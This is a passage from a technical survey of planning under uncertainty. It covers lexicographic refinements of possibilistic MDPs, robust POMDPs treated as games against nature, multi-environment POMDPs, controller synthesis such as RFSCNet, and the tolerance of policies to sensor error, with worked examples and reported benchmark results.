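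The repair works better when plans differ only in their dangers. If the founder could insure the savings and so rule out poverty, the plain criteria would still give 0.5 with or without insurance. The refined pessimist would insure, because after the first tie the uninsured plan has further paths that may go wrong and the insured plan has none. The repair can also guide an agent when every plan may fail. Suppose every route to a goal crosses a bridge that may collapse, and a reckless route then passes a pit that a careful one avoids. If the bridge collapsing and the agent falling into the pit are both fully plausible, both routes have pessimistic value 0. Their worst paths tie, but the next worst path ends in the pit on the reckless route and at the goal on the careful one, so the refined pessimist takes the careful route.

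Paul Weng had earlier tried a different refinement for single decisions in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012), which dates from 2005. He found that a criterion combining the pessimistic and optimistic values still left too many ties, so he proposed a finer one. Ben Amor and colleagues object that his method merges similar paths of the same plan, so it can't count them and some differences still drown.

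### What the repair costs

Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, while the lexicographic algorithm stores a table with a row for every path the policy may follow from that state. If each action has two possible results, a table for 25 steps can have 2²⁵ rows, or about 34 million, each with 51 entries.

Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Policies for Stationary Possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, therefore keep only the first l rows and c columns of each sorted table. They prove that cutting the tables after every round gives the same result as cutting them once at the end, so the large tables never have to be built. With l = c = 1, this is the ordinary algorithm. Adding rows always makes the comparison finer, but adding columns may not, and Ben Amor and colleagues show that it can even reverse the ranking of two plans.

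Without a deadline, paths never end and full tables would grow forever, but the shortened tables stop changing after finitely many rounds. Ben Amor and colleagues compare shortening the tables to discounting. Keeping a single entry is a "very drastic" discount, and keeping a larger table is a milder one. They also prove that some finite table size gives the same policy as the full comparison, but nobody knows that size in advance.

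They tested the optimistic version on random problems with 25 states, four actions and two possible results per action, using 100 problems per setting. With tables of 40 by 40, the shortened algorithm took less than a second for 25 steps. With tables of 200 by 200, it found the same solution as the full algorithm in about 90 per cent of cases. This share fell as the number of steps grew, but they report that it never dropped below 70 per cent. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a whole policy and improving it, needed about half as many rounds as value iteration (9.7 against 20.2 with tables of 10 by 10), but was only slightly faster.

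The 2019 experiments give an idea of how common drowning is. On random decision trees, at most 82 per cent of the policies that the ordinary algorithms returned under either criterion were also best under the refined comparison, and the share fell as the trees grew deeper. On random Markov decision processes, for which Ben Amor and colleagues report the optimistic case, the share was at most 60 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the refined criterion, not how well the policies would turn out in practice. If the refined pessimist is wrong to save in the start-up example, agreeing with it is no advantage.

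The refined rankings can also be expressed as expected utilities, with probabilities and utilities spaced so widely that no number of lower-level differences can outweigh one at a higher level. For a tree with two steps, Ben Amor and colleagues turn the levels 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 into 1, 0.2, 0.001 and 10⁻¹⁰, and the level 0.1 into 10⁻⁹¹. An ordinary probabilistic planner could then compute the policies, but because of rounding errors on such small numbers, fewer than 80 per cent of its policies in their tests were best under the refined comparison.

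### Breaking ties between sets of probabilities

The same objection applies to planners that use uncertainty sets. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends in state 2 and nothing in state 1. In state 1 it has two actions, which take it to state 2 with probabilities ξ and 2ξ, and the designer knows only that ξ is between 0 and 0.5. From state 2 it returns to state 1 with probability 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so an agent that starts in state 1 never leaves, and every policy is worth 0. But the second action is better for every other ξ. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ at 0.5, always choosing the second action is worth about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

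To fix this, they also require the policy to be *best-effort*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that some policy always has both this property and the best worst case, provided that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Their algorithm finds one by computing the policies with the best worst case, then keeping those with the best best case. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from the two extremes. Because the algorithm uses the best case only to choose among policies with the same guarantee, it cannot weaken that guarantee.

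In their grid experiment, an agent can make each move in two ways. One has a fixed probability of slipping. The other has a range of probabilities whose upper end is that fixed value, so it is never worse. PRISM, a popular tool for analysing such models, mostly took the action listed first in the model file. It chose the better action in 85 to 90 per cent of states when that action was listed first, but in 21 to 23 per cent when it was listed second. Adding the best-case step raised this to 100 per cent. Running time rose from about 2 seconds to 4 on a grid of 100 squares, and from about 49 seconds to 54 on one of 10,000.

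By the same standard, the agent at the doors should take its nine free readings, since they never hurt and usually help. But if each reading carries a penalty of 0.01, the plans no longer tie, and the reckless one still wins. Abate and colleagues name policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case as a next step. Such a policy could take the readings despite the penalty, if the designer accepted a slightly lower guarantee.

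### Hidden states

Neither repair yet covers an agent with imperfect sensors. Abate and colleagues assume that the agent sees its state. So do Ben Amor and colleagues, whose 2018 plans for future work don't mention hidden states. Sabbadin's planner in *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) handles hidden states but uses the plain pessimistic criterion. *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* combines hidden states with a lexicographic order, but it ranks several objectives by importance, so it doesn't break ties between plans for a single objective.

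In principle, the lexicographic algorithm could treat each possibilistic belief as a state, since there are finitely many beliefs, but memory would be one obstacle. Sabbadin's seven-square room has 61,741 beliefs, and storing a 200-by-200 table for each would require about 2.5 billion entries.

A refinement that starts from beliefs also cannot distinguish ten agreeing readings from one, because repeated readings leave the belief at the doors unchanged. Comparing complete histories would distinguish them, since reaching the pit would then require ten wrong readings instead of one, but the number of histories grows with every reading. Even that comparison would only break ties, so a pessimist that retreats under the plain criterion would still retreat.

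Counting paths also creates a problem for an agent that can choose whether to look. If the agent must enter a door and does so at once, one path leads to the pit and one to the goal. Taking a reading first splits each path in two, and if a wrong reading is fully plausible, two fully plausible paths lead to the pit. Since the worst path leads to the pit either way, the refined pessimist compares the second-worst paths and enters without looking.

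## Sensor error as a game against nature

The possibilistic planners ignore repeated readings even when the sensor's errors are independent. A planner that uses sets of probabilities can count the readings, because each model in the set is an ordinary probabilistic model and can be updated by Bayes' rule. The usual framework is the *robust POMDP*. It has the states, actions, observations and rewards of an ordinary POMDP, but some of its transition and observation probabilities depend on unknown quantities. An uncertainty set U contains the combinations of values that these quantities may take. In the two-door example, the only unknown quantity is the accuracy q, and U is the interval from 0.6 to 0.9.

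Planners treat the choice of values from U as a move by nature. Let π be the agent's policy, θ nature's policy and rₜ the reward at step t. Over K steps, the two objectives are

- worst-case value: max over π of min over θ of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_K₋₁ | π, θ]
- best-case value: max over π of max over θ of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_K₋₁ | π, θ].

Nature works against the agent in the worst case and helps it in the best case. Most work on robust POMDPs concerns the worst case. If the problem has no deadline, the planner discounts later rewards.

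### Early models

Hideaki Itoh and Kiyohiko Nakamura studied POMDPs with imprecise parameters in 2007. Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, describe their approach as using "second-order beliefs", meaning beliefs about the imprecise probabilities. Itoh and Nakamura computed a set of policies, each optimal for at least one such belief, but the set does not determine which policy to use. A year later, Yaodong Ni and Zhi-Qiang Liu introduced bounded-parameter POMDPs, in which each parameter lies in an interval.

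In 2015, Takayuki Osogami proved that if the uncertainty set is convex, the worst-case value can still be a convex function of the agent's belief, as it is in an ordinary POMDP. Standard algorithms rely on this property because they store a list of plans, each with a value that is linear in the belief, and the maximum of linear functions is always convex.

These models make different, often unstated, assumptions about what nature can do. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) made these assumptions explicit in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* and showed that they affect both the value and the best policy.

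### Fixed faults and changing conditions

Bovy and colleagues use the term *stickiness* for whether nature's choices stay fixed. Their example is a delivery drone that does not know exactly how likely each move is to succeed. If a dented blade makes the drone drift, the probability of drifting is unknown but constant, so nature chooses once (full stickiness). If wind makes it drift, the probability can change, so nature chooses again at every step (zero stickiness). Stickiness can also be partial. A town may try out several positions for the monitors that watch its no-fly zones, and the probability of detection can change until the town settles on one, after which it stays fixed.

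The distinction makes no difference in many problems with visible states. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that the two assumptions give the same value if nature can choose separately for each state and action, a condition called *rectangularity*. The agent then needs no memory, because its best action depends only on the present state, and nature has no reason to change its choice when the agent returns to a state. When states are hidden, the agent does need memory, and nature can take advantage of what has happened so far.

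Bovy and colleagues show this with a small example. The agent receives signal 1 or signal 2, each with probability 0.5. After signal 1, a hidden condition is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After signal 2, it is certainly Y. The agent then chooses action a or b without knowing which one will pay:

| Hidden condition | Reward of 200 | Reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| X | for a, with probability p | for b, with probability 1 − p |
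| Y | for b, with probability q | for a, with probability 1 − q |

The other action earns nothing. Nature chooses p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.9.

The agent can protect itself by randomising. Choosing *a* with probability ⅓ in X is worth 66⅔ whatever *p* is, and choosing *a* with probability ⅔ in Y is worth 66⅔ whatever *q* is. After signal 1 the condition is probably X, so the agent chooses *a* with probability ⅓. If the condition is Y, this is worth only 33⅓ + 100*q*, so the average value after signal 1 is 63⅓ + 10*q*.

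If nature can choose again after the signal, it sets q to 0.1 after signal 1, and the agent earns 64⅓. After signal 2, the agent chooses action a with probability ⅔ and earns 66⅔. The overall value is the average, 65½.

If nature has to fix q before the signal, a low q also applies after signal 2. There the agent chooses action a with probability 0.7, which is worth 70 − 10q. The gain from a low q after signal 2 offsets the loss after signal 1, so the average is 66⅔ for every q.

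Bovy and colleagues treat only the worst case, but the same formulas give the best-case values.

| | Nature chooses once | Nature chooses again after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's probability of a after signal 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pessimist's probability of a after signal 2 | 7/10 | 2/3 |
| Worst-case value | 66⅔ | 65½ |
| Optimist's action after signal 1 | a | a |
| Optimist's action after signal 2 | b | b |
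| Best-case value | 171½ | 175½ |

Giving nature more freedom lowers the pessimist's value and raises the optimist's. The optimist has no reason to randomise, since it expects nature to favour whichever action it chooses. If nature is hostile instead, the optimist's policy may yield as little as 23½ when nature chooses once, and 19½ when nature can choose again.

The pessimist also earns less if it wrongly assumes that q is fixed. Suppose it makes that assumption and chooses action a with probability 0.7 after signal 2. Nature can then set q to 0.1 after signal 1 and to 0.9 after signal 2, which lowers the average to 62⅔. The policy designed for a changing q earns at least 65½ whether q is fixed or changes.

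The differences in this example are small. In a longer version, Bovy and colleagues also test an intermediate rule, under which a quantity becomes fixed once it may have affected a transition. The value is about 74.0 if nature chooses once, 71.9 under the intermediate rule and 70.8 if nature can always choose again.

### Who moves first

The order of moves can matter far more. In another of Bovy and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses once between actions a and b. Action a earns 300 with probability p, and b earns 300 with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before it sets p, it chooses 0.1 against a and 0.9 against b, so every policy is worth 30. If nature sets p first and the agent doesn't see it, the agent can toss a coin and expect 150 whatever p is.

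Tossing a coin helps only because nature can't react to the result. An agent that always took the same action could be sure of only 30 in either case. The example also depends on both actions sharing a single p. If each had its own probability, nature could make both bad in advance, and the value would be 30 in either order. The optimist expects 270 in either order.

In another example from Bovy and colleagues, nature chooses separately for the two actions, but its choices carry over to later steps. The value is 40 if the agent moves first and about 51.4 if nature does.

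In either order, nature chooses the probabilities before chance determines the outcome. The earlier calculation for the two doors looked back at the readings and assumed the worst accuracy for each, so an agent with a sensor of changing accuracy needed twelve favourable readings to outweigh a contrary one. In a robust POMDP, nature has to set the accuracy before it knows whether the reading will be right. Its best choice is then always 0.6, because a more accurate reading is more likely to move the agent's lead towards the correct door. Entering on a lead of six is therefore the best policy in the worst case, and seven favourable readings are enough to outweigh a contrary one even if the accuracy can change.

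### What the opponent knows

Nature may also observe things that the agent doesn't, or the reverse, so Bovy and colleagues' definition gives each player private observations as well as public ones. Their model has no separate probabilities for sensor errors, but it can represent an unreliable sensor by including the latest reading in the state. At the doors, one such state is "goal on the left, last reading right". The probability of a wrong reading is then the probability of moving to a state that contains one.

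Chang and White study a case in which the opponent is a real adversary, who tries to put a toxin into the liquid egg products made at a plant. The manager defending the plant doesn't know what the adversary wants, what they have observed or whether they are rational. Chang and White therefore have the manager predict the worst response to each possible defence, using the manager's own information. This turns the problem into one for a single decision-maker, but the value may no longer be a convex function of the belief.

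A simpler example shows why. A guard knows that money is in one of two vaults, each equally likely, and an intruder can open only one. If the guard assumes that the intruder knows only what the guard knows, the guard expects the money to be safe half the time. If the guard then learns which vault holds the money, the guard assumes that the intruder knows it too and expects the money never to be safe. Free information has lowered the expected value, which cannot happen with a convex value function. In Chang and White's problem, the loss of convexity also rules out the standard algorithms, so they compute a lower bound on the value instead.

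### From planning problem to two-player game

Bovy and colleagues translate any robust POMDP into a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which two players influence a changing state that neither may see fully. The game is zero-sum, since nature loses whatever the agent gains. If the agent moves first, each round has three steps:

1. The agent receives its observations and chooses an action.
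2. Nature receives its own observations, sees the action and chooses values from U that agree with any values already fixed.
3. The state changes at random according to those values, and the game records any that are now fixed.

If nature moves first, it chooses before it sees the action. The agent never sees nature's choice directly.

Bovy and colleagues prove that each policy of the agent or nature in the robust POMDP corresponds to exactly one policy in the game, and that corresponding pairs earn the same expected reward. Stickiness changes which game results from the translation. If nothing is fixed, the game has only |S| + |S| · |A| states. If nature's first choice is permanent, the game's states must also record that choice, which can take infinitely many values in an interval. Rasouli and Saghafian had shown in 2018 that, under a rectangularity assumption, a zero-sum game of this kind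 can be turned into a robust POMDP.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Bovy and colleagues prove that the game has one whenever the number of steps is fixed, and that

max over π of min over θ of E[total reward] = min over θ of max over π of E[total reward].

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest limit nature can place on the agent's reward. The example with two signals shows both sides when nature chooses once. The pessimist's policy guarantees 66⅔ for every p and q. If nature sets both p and q to 1/3, each action is worth 66⅔ in X and in Y, so no policy can earn more.

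The order of moves still matters when the equation holds, because the equation compares whole policies within one game, and the order determines which game that is. In the coin-tossing example, both sides equal 30 if nature sees the action and 150 if it doesn't.

The result holds for any degree of stickiness and either order of moves, and it doesn't require rectangularity. It requires finitely many states, actions and observations, and nature may randomise over only finitely many choices at a time. The agent may have to randomise too, as it does in both examples. The standard existence theorems don't apply because nature can choose any of infinitely many points in an interval, so Bovy and colleagues' proof uses a theorem for games in which only one player has infinitely many options.

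They leave open whether an equilibrium always exists for discounted problems with no deadline. Jafarpour and Coogan's contraction argument doesn't settle this, because it assumes the agent sees the state. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the policy.

### "The pessimistic policy" depends on nature's powers

To get the pessimistic policy for a sensor with an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9, a designer also has to specify whether the accuracy can change, whether it can differ between states, what nature sees, and whether nature moves before or after the agent. With the same intervals, different choices gave two different policies in the example with two signals, and values of 30 and 150 in the example with the coin.

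Published methods differ in when nature chooses. Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier works. In four, including Osogami's, nature chooses again at each step after seeing the agent's action. In the other two, nature chooses once, before the agent acts. Saghafian's work is among the four because of how his algorithm operates, but he defines his problem in terms of a single fixed, unknown model. The worst case his algorithm computes is therefore not quite the one in his definition.

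Giving nature every power is cautious, because a policy's guarantee against the strongest opponent also holds against any weaker one, but that guarantee may be too weak to guide a choice. In the coin-tossing example, every policy guarantees 30 against an opponent that sees the action, so a planner that assumes such an opponent has no reason to toss the coin. If nature can't see the action, tossing the coin guarantees 150. The tie at 30 is the same kind that left the start-up founder without advice.

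The cause of the error is a better guide. A miscalibrated camera has a fixed error rate, while fog comes and goes, but neither reacts to what the robot is about to do. Letting nature see the action first is therefore hard to justify in these cases. It may be right for an intruder who watches a guard.

### When the true model is one of a short list

Sometimes the designer has several complete models and doesn't know which is right. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study this case. Nature chooses one model from a finite list at the start and can't change it. The agent looks for the policy whose lowest value across the list is highest:

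max over π of min over i of (value of π in model i).

The paper's example is an endangered bird whose population is low, middling or high, but observers can report only "low" or "high". One expert thinks that if managers control feral cats, a low population stays low 60 per cent of the time, while another puts this at 20 per cent. A third agrees with the first about the cats but thinks observers will report a middling population as low 40 per cent of the time, not 50 per cent. The experts therefore disagree both about how the population changes and about how the sensor reports it.

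Bovy and colleagues solve such problems by adding the number of the correct model to the hidden state. This number never changes, so the agent can learn about it from its readings. The result is an ordinary POMDP except that nature chooses the initial belief. For a finite list of plans, let vₖ(i) be the value of plan k in model i. The agent and nature then solve a pair of linear programs:

- The agent chooses probabilities wₖ for the plans to maximise the lowest value, over i, of Σₖ wₖ vₖ(i).
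- Nature chooses probabilities bᵢ for the models to minimise the highest value, over k, of Σᵢ bᵢ vₖ(i).

Both programs have the same optimal value. Nature's solution is the least favourable prior from Wald's theory, but an agent that adopts this prior and picks an arbitrary best plan for it may not be safe. In one of Bovy and colleagues' examples, action a earns 1 in the first model and −1 in the second, while b does the opposite. The least favourable prior gives each model probability one half, so both actions are worth 0 under it. But either action alone loses 1 in one of the models, and only an even mixture guarantees 0.

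Listing every plan is feasible only for tiny problems. Bovy and colleagues therefore adapt heuristic search value iteration, an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief and searches where they are far apart. Their version finds the worst initial belief according to the current lower bound, searches once from there, and repeats these steps until the bounds at the worst belief are close enough.

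They tested it on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance, but the reliability of the check depends on how far away the rock is. The rover knows how many rocks are good but not which ones, and each possibility is a separate model. These are the results on a grid of three squares by three:

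| Rocks | Good rocks | Worst-case value of the robust policy | Value if the rover knows the right model | Value if it assumes a wrong model | Seconds for the robust policy | Seconds for all models separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.55 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 42 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 14.17 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 775 | 44 |
| 4 | 1 | 14.37 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 2,841 | 44 |
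| 3 | 2 | 22.56 | 23.75 to 26.22 | 5.70 to 9.07 | 891 | 164 |

The robust policy does almost as well as a policy planned with the right model, and far better than one planned with a wrong model. The main disadvantage is computing time, which rises steeply with the number of models. With five rocks, one of them good, the algorithm did not finish within the one-hour limit.

The comparison with a wrong model is a lenient test, though. A rover that is certain which rocks are good has no reason to check them, so it samples bad ones. A rover that started with equal probability on every model would also check, and might do nearly as well as the robust one in such a symmetrical problem. Bovy and colleagues did not include such a rover, so the results show the benefit of accounting for uncertainty more clearly than the benefit of pessimism.

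Bovy and colleagues also randomly generated seven versions of the bird problem. Within an hour, the algorithm solved five when the experts disagreed only about observations, two when they disagreed only about transitions, and one when they disagreed about both. The researchers conclude that uncertain observation functions are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. The difference may be due more to model size than to anything fundamental, because they also prove that disagreement about transitions can always be rewritten as disagreement about observations and rewards. The rewritten model has to track what would happen under every expert's model at once, so three states and three experts require 27 states.

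## Testing worst-case policies on benchmark problems

Bovy and colleagues' algorithm can compute a policy close to the best one for a short list of models, but it ran out of time on some RockSample problems with only a few dozen states per model. When a sensor's accuracy can lie anywhere in an interval, the list of models is infinite. Planners for larger problems therefore usually look for a good policy that uses little memory, then compute its worst-case performance.

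### Turning sensor errors into transitions

Most of these planners allow uncertain transition probabilities but require that each state always produces the same observation. A designer can still use them for an unreliable sensor by including the latest reading in the state, as in the game against nature. Each new state is then a pair (s, o), of which the agent sees only the reading o, and the new transition probabilities are

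T′((s, o), a, (s′, o′)) = T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o′).

In the two-door example, suppose the goal is on the left and the sensor's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9. Taking a reading then leads to "goal on the left, reading left" with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and to "goal on the left, reading right" with probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

The new model has at most |S| · |Ω| states, so the conversion takes little computation. Bovy and colleagues gave a general version in 2024. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, notes that the conversion lets researchers concentrate on uncertain transitions. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (October 2026), for example, still puts all the uncertainty in the transition function.

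The conversion is exact only if the solver uses the same unknown accuracy in every transition that depends on it. Solvers that assume rectangularity let nature choose separately for each state and action. Since the new states include the latest reading, nature can then give the sensor one accuracy after a reading of "left" and another after "right". The resulting guarantee is valid for a sensor with a single fixed accuracy, but it may be lower than necessary. In the door example, separate choices don't lower the guarantee, because an accuracy of 0.6 is the worst choice in every state.

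### Policies without memory

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, looked only for *memoryless* policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, from the latest observation alone. Let σ(o, a) be the probability of action a after observation o. To guarantee that the agent reaches a target with some required probability, the planner needs a number p(s) for each state. It is 1 at the targets, and elsewhere it must satisfy

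p(s) ≤ Σₐ σ(o, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) p(s′)

for every transition function P in the uncertainty set, where o is the observation in s.

This gives infinitely many constraints, one for each P. But the right-hand side is linear in P, so it is lowest at a corner of the set that the intervals describe. With two possible next states there are at most two corners, so the planner only has to check those.

The products of the unknowns σ and p are harder to handle because they make the problem non-convex. Suilen and colleagues rewrite each product using the identity 2yz = (y + z)² − (y² + z²). They keep the convex part, (y + z)², and replace the rest with its tangent at the current guess. A standard solver can solve the resulting convex problem, and the solution becomes the next guess. After each round they compute the policy's actual worst case and stop once it meets the requirement.

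In the largest test by Suilen and colleagues, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder for 40 seconds. The problem has 175,861 states. In the *nominal* model, the single model a designer would use if there were no uncertainty, each observation of the intruder is correct with probability 0.95. They also tried two intervals for this probability. The table gives the solver's time in seconds.

| Required probability of no collision | Accuracy 0.95 | Accuracy 0.90 to 0.95 | Accuracy 0.75 to 0.95 |
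|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 40 | 107 |
| 0.93 | 137 | 637 | 1,314 |
| 0.95 | 274 | 1,476 | no policy found |
| 0.97 | 340 | no policy found | no policy found |

A less certain sensor therefore lowered the safety level the planner could guarantee. Another policy might still guarantee more, because the method can stop at a poor local solution and a policy with memory might do better. In the two-door problem, a memoryless agent knows only its latest reading. At an accuracy of 0.6, following that reading is worth −34, so the agent always retreats, even if it could take a hundred readings.

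### Planning against the current worst case

A *finite-state controller* is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the next node and the action, or the probability of each action. At the doors, an agent that enters on a lead of six needs eleven nodes, one for each lead from −5 to 5. In 2021, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the convex-optimisation approach to controllers whose size and structure the designer fixes in advance.

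Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, find controllers by a loop with three steps:

1. Compute a controller for one model from the uncertainty set.
2. Compute the controller's worst-case performance over the whole set.
3. Find a model in the set that is as bad as possible for this controller, and go back to step 1 with that model.

Suppose the agent at the doors gets a fixed number of readings before it has to enter or retreat, and the loop starts with an accuracy of 0.75. The best plan for that accuracy is to enter on a lead of three. The worst accuracy for this plan is 0.6, and the best plan for 0.6 is to enter on a lead of six. The worst accuracy for the new plan is again 0.6, so the loop has found the pessimistic policy.

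The loop can also cycle forever. In the coin-tossing example, action a succeeds with probability p and action b with probability 1 − p. If the agent plans to choose a, the worst p is 0.1. The best plan for that p is to choose b, for which the worst p is 0.9. The best plan for 0.9 is to choose a again. The loop never reaches the plan of tossing a coin to choose between a and b, which has a much better guarantee than either plan.

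Galesloot and colleagues say the loop converges, though only to a local optimum, if each new controller does better than the previous one and step 3 finds the worst case. In the circular example, the new plan is never better than the old one in the worst case. Their implementation can't guarantee improvement either, so the final policy isn't proven to be the best. The implementation keeps the best controller from all the rounds, with a limit on how badly that controller can do.

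### From a neural network to a controller

Their implementation, RFSCNet, gets its controllers from a recurrent neural network. Such a network updates an internal list of numbers after each observation, so it can store a summary of the past. In each round, RFSCNet does the following:

1. It computes an approximate policy for the current model and simulates 256 runs of up to 200 steps.
2. It trains the network to choose the same actions as that policy after the same observations.
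3. It groups similar internal states of the network into clusters. Each cluster becomes a memory node, and the network supplies the node's actions and its next node for each observation.

Converting the network to a controller makes it possible to compute the worst case, whereas a network's performance can only be measured by running simulations. The controller and the uncertain model together form a chain of states with interval probabilities, and dynamic programming finds the chain's worst case. The calculation lets nature choose different probabilities for different memory nodes, which would require it to see the agent's memory, so the result may overstate the danger but never understates it. To get a single model for the next round, RFSCNet solves a linear program that uses the same probabilities at every node.

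The approximate policy usually comes from Q_MDP, an older method that values each action as if the agent would see the true state after its next step. Q_MDP is fast, but it gives the agent no reason to act to gather information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. Planning in RFSCNet is therefore pessimistic about the model but optimistic about what the agent will learn, as with the optimistic robots, which had no reason to look before walking on.

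### Results on four problems

Galesloot and colleagues tested RFSCNet on four problems with between 4,261 and 13,552 states. In Aircraft, another collision problem, the probability that the pilot responds and the probability that the intruder changes direction both lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three problems, a robot on a grid has to stay away from patrols (Avoid), get past a faster pursuer (Evade) or catch another robot before it leaves (Intercept). In these three, the probability that a move covers several squares instead of one lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Each action carries a penalty of 1, and bad states such as crashes add a further 100.

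The table shows worst-case costs, so lower is better. The lower limit is the cost for an agent that always sees the state. The other columns give medians over 20 runs with at most nine memory nodes. RFSCNet used either k-means or a second neural network for clustering. The last column is for a version that used the second network but trained only on the model in the middle of the intervals.

| Problem | Lower limit | RFSCNet, k-means | RFSCNet, second network | Middle model only, second network |
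|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 103.30 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 18.51 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.61 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 56.20 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

The last two columns test pessimism most directly, because they differ only in the models used for training. Training against the worst case lowered the worst-case cost in Aircraft and Intercept but raised it slightly in Avoid and Evade. The pattern was similar with k-means. RFSCNet beat every simpler version in Aircraft and Intercept, but in Evade a version that ignored the uncertainty could do better. In Avoid, a version that always assumed the upper ends of the intervals did slightly better, but the other simple versions did very badly. Galesloot and colleagues conclude that planning for a single model is unreliable, because the designer can't tell in advance which model will work.

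The 2021 convex-optimisation method had a worst-case cost of 116.03 in Aircraft and 37.97 in Evade with three memory nodes. It did worse with nine nodes, possibly because the extra variables led it to poorer local solutions. It did better than RFSCNet with three nodes in Intercept, where the robot has to gather information and Q_MDP is weak. It was also faster, taking 19 minutes in Aircraft with three nodes, while RFSCNet took almost three hours in its slowest configuration.

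The intervals in all four problems describe how pilots, aircraft and robots move, and none of the problems has an uncertain sensor. The results therefore apply to unknown sensor error rates only through the conversion of those rates into transitions.

### What robustness costs when the nominal model is right

Galesloot and colleagues report only worst-case costs, which don't show how much a robust controller gives up if the nominal model turns out to be right. The RockSample results of Bovy and colleagues allow a rough estimate. With two rocks, their robust rover lost at most 12 per cent compared with a rover that knew the right model, and at least 5 per cent in the model where it did worst. With four rocks, the figures are about 20 and 16 per cent.

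RockSample is a mild test, though, because the rover can check a rock again before it commits itself.

In the door problem, the main drawback of a robust policy is that it takes longer. Suppose the agent keeps taking readings until one door has the required lead. If the true accuracy is 0.9, it needs about 2.4 readings on average to reach a lead of two and 7.5 to reach a lead of six. If readings carry no penalty, waiting for a lead of six is slightly better, since the expected reward for entering is 10.0 instead of 8.7. If each reading reduces the reward by 1, waiting for a lead of six yields about 2.5, compared with 6.2 for a lead of two.

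### How far may the sensor drift?

A designer may already have a policy but not know how wrong the sensor model is. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how wrong the model can be before the policy performs unacceptably. They give the example of ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system whose policy comes from Q_MDP and an approximate observation function.

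Let O be the assumed observation function, V(π, O) the value of the policy π under it, and Δ the largest acceptable loss. The *Policy Observation Robustness Problem* is to find the largest δ between 0 and 1 such that

V(π, O) − V(π, O′) ≤ Δ

for every observation function O′ whose probabilities all differ from those of O by at most δ. Readings that are impossible under O must stay impossible.

Suppose the designer at the doors assumes an accuracy of 0.9, readings are free, and the policy must not lose money on average. An agent that enters on a lead of two breaks even at an accuracy of 0.76, so its tolerance, the amount accuracy can fall before the agent loses money on average, is 0.14. The tolerance rises to 0.22 for a lead of three and 0.30 for a lead of six. The designer doesn't have to state an interval for the accuracy in advance, and can later compare the tolerance with what is known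 about the sensor.

### Searching for the largest tolerance

Increasing δ admits more observation functions and excludes none, so the policy's worst case cannot improve. *Robust Interval Search*, the algorithm of Kraske and colleagues, can therefore use binary search to find δ. It tests δ = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. After 24 halvings, it has found δ to within 10⁻⁷.

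Each test requires the worst case for one value of δ. In the *sticky* version of the problem, the errors depend only on the state and the action. In the *non-sticky* version, nature can also vary them with the full history, and the worst case is easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that nature gains nothing by looking at more than the state and the controller's current node, because these determine how the agent will behave from then on, so the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. The sticky version has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, because nature has to choose one error rate that works well for it across all nodes.

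Multiplying transition and observation probabilities can introduce an error into the calculation. Suppose a robot ends up in one of two rooms, each with a known probability of 0.5, and its sensor identifies the room correctly with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that the robot is in a given room and gets a correct reading is then between 0.3 and 0.45, and the probability that it is there and gets a wrong reading is between 0.05 and 0.2. If the solver is given only these intervals, nature can choose 0.45 and 0.2 for one room and 0.3 and 0.05 for the other. The four numbers add up to one, but they put the robot in the first room 65 per cent of the time, even though that probability is known to be 0.5. Kraske and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step in two, so that the robot moves first and the sensor reads its position afterwards.

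The non-sticky tolerance is never larger than the sticky one, so it is safe to use for a sensor with fixed errors. The two are equal in the door problem, because a less accurate reading hurts the agent at every node. They differ for a rover deciding whether to cross a patch of sand. The rover measures the size of the grains and then their texture, and it can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular.

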